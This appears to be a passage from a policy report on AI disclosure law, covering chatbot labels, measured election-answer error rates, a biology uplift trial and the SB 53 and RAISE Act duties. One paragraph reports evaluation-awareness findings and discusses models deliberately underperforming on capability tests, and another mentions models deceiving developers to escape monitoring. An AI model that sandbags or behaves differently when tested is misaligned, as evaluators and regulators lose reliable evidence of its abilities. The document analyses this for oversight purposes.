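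ITIF wants parental controls, digital literacy lessons, crisis referrals and more research, particularly on children. It even suggests that companies should agree on disclosures about emotional dependence, so it objects partly to legal compulsion.

Child-safety groups also think labels are not enough, but they would put the duty on companies. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation drafted for three consumer and children's groups, requires a "not human" notice before the first reply and every hour afterward. The January draft combined the notices with risk assessments and strict liability for injuries. The June version added a duty to disable, for users under 18, any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of suicide, dependence or compulsive use. ABC News reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, considers New York's law the strongest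 state law on children and AI. Neither the bill nor Steyer directly addresses ITIF's evidence on labels, and the hourly notice has no better support than the three-hour one.

The two sides differ most over what happens when parents do nothing, which is common. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had its parental supervision turned on. Controls that parents must turn on would therefore miss most children, even if a warning explained them well. SB 1119's limits apply from the start, and if no parent links an account, the company may not relax them.

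## What evidence should precede disclosures about model capabilities?

Some capability disclosures, like warnings about dependence, are meant to protect the person who reads them. For example, a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is meant for users who might rely on a wrong answer. But a notice to users can't protect people from a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. A disclosure about that danger helps only if it reaches people who can act on it, such as regulators, independent evaluators, and the agencies and companies that would defend against an attack.

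### Accuracy notices

In March 2026 New York's legislature passed a 30-line bill that would have required generative AI systems to carry a notice that their output may be inaccurate, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The New York State Senate (2025) summarized the notice as one that would "consistently apprise the user." The bill was introduced after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the bill's two sponsors.

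Governor Hochul vetoed the bill in November. She called it "one-size-fits-all" and objected that it would cover artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

Every generative model makes errors, so nobody disputes the hazard. But trials of "can make mistakes" notices have had mixed results, most people already believe the message, and users tend to stop noticing a notice that is always there. The weak evidence that the notice would work was at least as good a reason for the veto as the bill's breadth.

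### Measured error rates

Users could learn something new from a measured error rate. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

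Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If errors were independent, a voter who asked five questions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one bad answer from Claude and a 41% chance from ChatGPT. New York's bill would have required the same warning on both products despite this difference.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the method, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers (NPR, 2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

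An earlier test has the same weakness. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to six models in June. OpenAI's model gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Anthropic's 64%. With 150 English answers per model, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But the study reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Both tests put ChatGPT well ahead of Claude, but both may have measured something slightly different from what voters see. A law that required disclosure of error rates should require testers to use the public version.

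It would also have to define an error. In the June test, 12% of English answers were outdated or inaccurate, but the figure rises to 29% if it includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. The tests used different questions, products and definitions, so nobody can rank products by comparing figures across tests. If companies could choose the test, each would choose the one that made it look best.

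### How quickly a rate expires

Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, found that five leading models often gave inaccurate or misleading election answers. The finding was useful before the 2024 election, but it provides almost no evidence about the products people used in 2026.

A rate can go out of date much faster than that. Around February 2, 2026, during a study described in States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for many queries and began returning lists of links. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a system that puts the same questions to models every week. It recorded that GPT-5 refused to answer questions about abortion more often while Texas was debating a bill on the subject, then returned to its earlier refusal rate a week later. Answers also differ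 between users, because products now remember personal details. And a model's answer about a registration deadline can become wrong when the state moves the deadline, even if the model hasn't changed.

Metaxa and Engler conclude that continuous monitoring should replace one-off tests. This looks feasible for error rates. If answers are independent, a tester needs about 45 answers from each product to tell an error rate of one in ten from one in three, and about 500 to measure a rate of 14% to within three percentage points. The nonprofit's project had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. Getting access is harder. Meta offered no developer interface comparable to the other companies', so de la Fuente and colleagues had to type the 400 prompts for its product by hand. A law could require companies to let approved testers query the consumer product automatically.

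### Should a rate replace the generic notice?

A chatbot's error rate probably does not belong on the screen. A rate for voting questions doesn't apply to medical ones, and a single rate for everything depends on the mix of questions. A low rate could also reassure people too much. More importantly, the rate seldom changes what the user should do. Someone who misses a registration deadline loses the chance to vote, and checking the date takes a minute, so a voter should check it whether the error rate is one in ten or one in three. A link to the state's election office, shown when somebody asks about voting, would serve that voter better than either a percentage or "AI can make mistakes." Nobody appears to have tested such a link against the generic notice, and a company could do so cheaply.

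Rates are more useful to buyers choosing between products, such as school districts and newsrooms, and to the companies. A company can improve a bad score by improving its product, whereas a generic notice applies however good the product is. After the October results, Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. A legislature could reasonably require dated, product-specific rates for a few subjects where errors do serious damage. It wouldn't need to prove harm first, because the rates would be presented only as test results.

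### From a dangerous-capability test to a disclosure

Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure, because nobody can let test subjects try to make a weapon. A developer first defines a threshold, such as a model's ability to give a novice substantial help toward a biological weapon. Its evaluators then test whether the model has reached it. The cheapest tests are written ones that measure laboratory knowledge. Evaluators may also have experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The most expensive method is an uplift trial, which randomly gives some people access to the model and compares their performance with that of people who have only the internet. The developer uses the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, adds safeguards if it has, and summarizes all this in the system card.

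Anthropic made two such decisions in the autumn of 2026. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the company's lower biology threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

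A threshold decision, unlike an error rate, is a judgment based on several kinds of imperfect evidence. Outsiders can assess the decision only if they know what the evidence was.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public uplift trial for laboratory biology shows how weak even good evidence can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught the participants the methods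 or told them which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In molecular cloning, another task, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

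The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. The confidence interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no effect.

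Leading models outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet novices who had those models for eight weeks usually failed at the practical tasks in the trial. A disclosure that reported only the written scores would have overstated the danger, while one that reported only the trial's main result would have left out the signs that the models helped in part.

### Why an old trial can't clear a new model

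Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, and developers had released stronger models by then. The trial's participants failed partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and materials, a kind of mistake that better models make less often. Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold is therefore compatible with the trial's results.

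Old evidence is more useful for showing that a new model is risky than for showing that it is safe. If a trial had found that a mid-2025 model gave novices substantial help, a regulator could reasonably presume that its successors would too, unless their safeguards were better. A finding of no help does not justify presuming the same of later models, so a developer that relies on an old trial to call a new model safe should have to show that the new model is no better at the relevant tasks, perhaps by giving both models the same written tests.

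Models that suspect they are being tested create a similar imbalance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. Such evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a capability evaluation, the worry is that it may deliberately do worse. The institute's figure doesn't show that any model has done this on a biology test, but it makes a low score less reassuring, since evaluators can't be sure whether the model was unable to do the task or held back. A high score remains convincing, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

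Uplift trials give a model fewer cues that it is being tested, because a novice who asks about a failed cell culture day after day looks much like an ordinary student. Trials are slow, though, and written tests are quick but easier to recognize. Developers should report results from both, along with how often the model appeared to detect a test.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came out of the same dispute as the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended more transparency and a system for reporting harm. In a staff analysis, the California Assembly (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows SB 53 closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).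 Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Both laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They impose the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The table lists the main duties, based on the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the RAISE Act amendment published by the New York State Senate.

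| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; at each release, summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary of the training data |
| Sent to government | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule the state agrees to | Notice that a model has passed the computing threshold; technical documents on request |
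| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |

In all three laws, the trigger for most duties is the size of the model, the size of the company or a new release. None requires evidence that a model is dangerous before the developer must assess it. That is sensible, because the assessments produce the evidence. California and New York require developers to publish the results even when they find no danger, so outsiders can compare the number of models found dangerous with the number assessed, which case reports don't allow. The EU act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but doesn't itself require them to publish the test results.

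Incident reports have a much higher trigger. Under both state laws, a "critical safety incident" usually means that somebody has already been hurt. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would not count until it led to death or injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's "reasonable belief" is worded like FDA's "reasonable evidence", but it concerns whether an incident has happened, not whether a product is likely to cause one. An agency that wanted early warning would need reports of near misses.

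The state laws also limit catastrophic risks to those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. That exclusion makes marginal risk part of the legal test, and a trial with an internet-only comparison group is the natural way to measure it.

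### The comparison with drug labels

When FDA allows a warning about a reaction nobody has yet observed, it relies on data from related drugs or animals. Results from similar models and from written tests could serve the same purpose for AI. A developer could then disclose that a model might help someone make a weapon without waiting for a trial, but following FDA's practice, it should add that nobody has shown a novice succeeding with the model's help.

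FDA also reviews the evidence and the wording, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave much more to developers, who define their own thresholds, choose their own tests and write their own summaries. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition would apply to a company that hid a bad result, but probably not to one that ran a weak test and reported it honestly.

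The California and New York laws are also weaker than drug rules on timing. Drug warnings are due whenever reasonable evidence appears, while the two states' risk summaries are due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If researchers discover a month later that the model gives dangerous help, and nobody has been hurt, neither law clearly requires the developer to publish an update. Legislators could fix this by requiring a revised summary within a fixed period after new evidence changes the developer's assessment.

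### Could disclosure do harm?

A disclosure might help attackers by telling them which model to use. Disclosing only that a model has reached a threshold probably helps them little, because anyone can look up which models score best on public tests. Details are more dangerous, especially the prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Both state laws let developers redact information to protect public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They also allow redactions to protect trade secrets, which a company could use to hide an embarrassing weakness. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the redaction rules don't require it to send that version to the state. Sending it automatically to an agency would keep the details from attackers while letting the agency check the developer's reasons.

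Disclosing a dangerous capability can also advertise a model, because it suggests that the model is powerful, which may impress investors and customers. But reaching a capability threshold can oblige a company to add expensive safeguards and can attract regulators' attention, so companies also have reasons to understate the danger. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone which motive prevailed. Common tests, run or checked by outsiders, with results published for every large model, would leave less room for exaggeration or understatement. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to produce such tests. Metaxa and Engler note that a Stanford index of AI developers' transparency has shown meaningful declines.

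The objection that disclosure alarms people without giving them anything to do applies to labels. A banner saying that a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen would frighten ordinary users and might alert the few people who want that help. Legislators should not require such a banner, however strong the evidence that the model is dangerous.

The objection is much weaker against a technical report on a company's website. Most users will never read it, and the people who do can often act. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more carefully, health agencies can prepare, and evaluators can try to reproduce the result. Voters can't protect themselves individually, but they can press for rules, which they have little reason to do if the findings stay secret. Some reports will still reach the news and cause alarm, sometimes falsely. Stating how uncertain a finding is would limit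 the damage, as it did in the experiments with weather forecasts. FDA's advice to name an action applies here too, but the action should be addressed to whoever can take it, such as a DNA supplier or a state health department.
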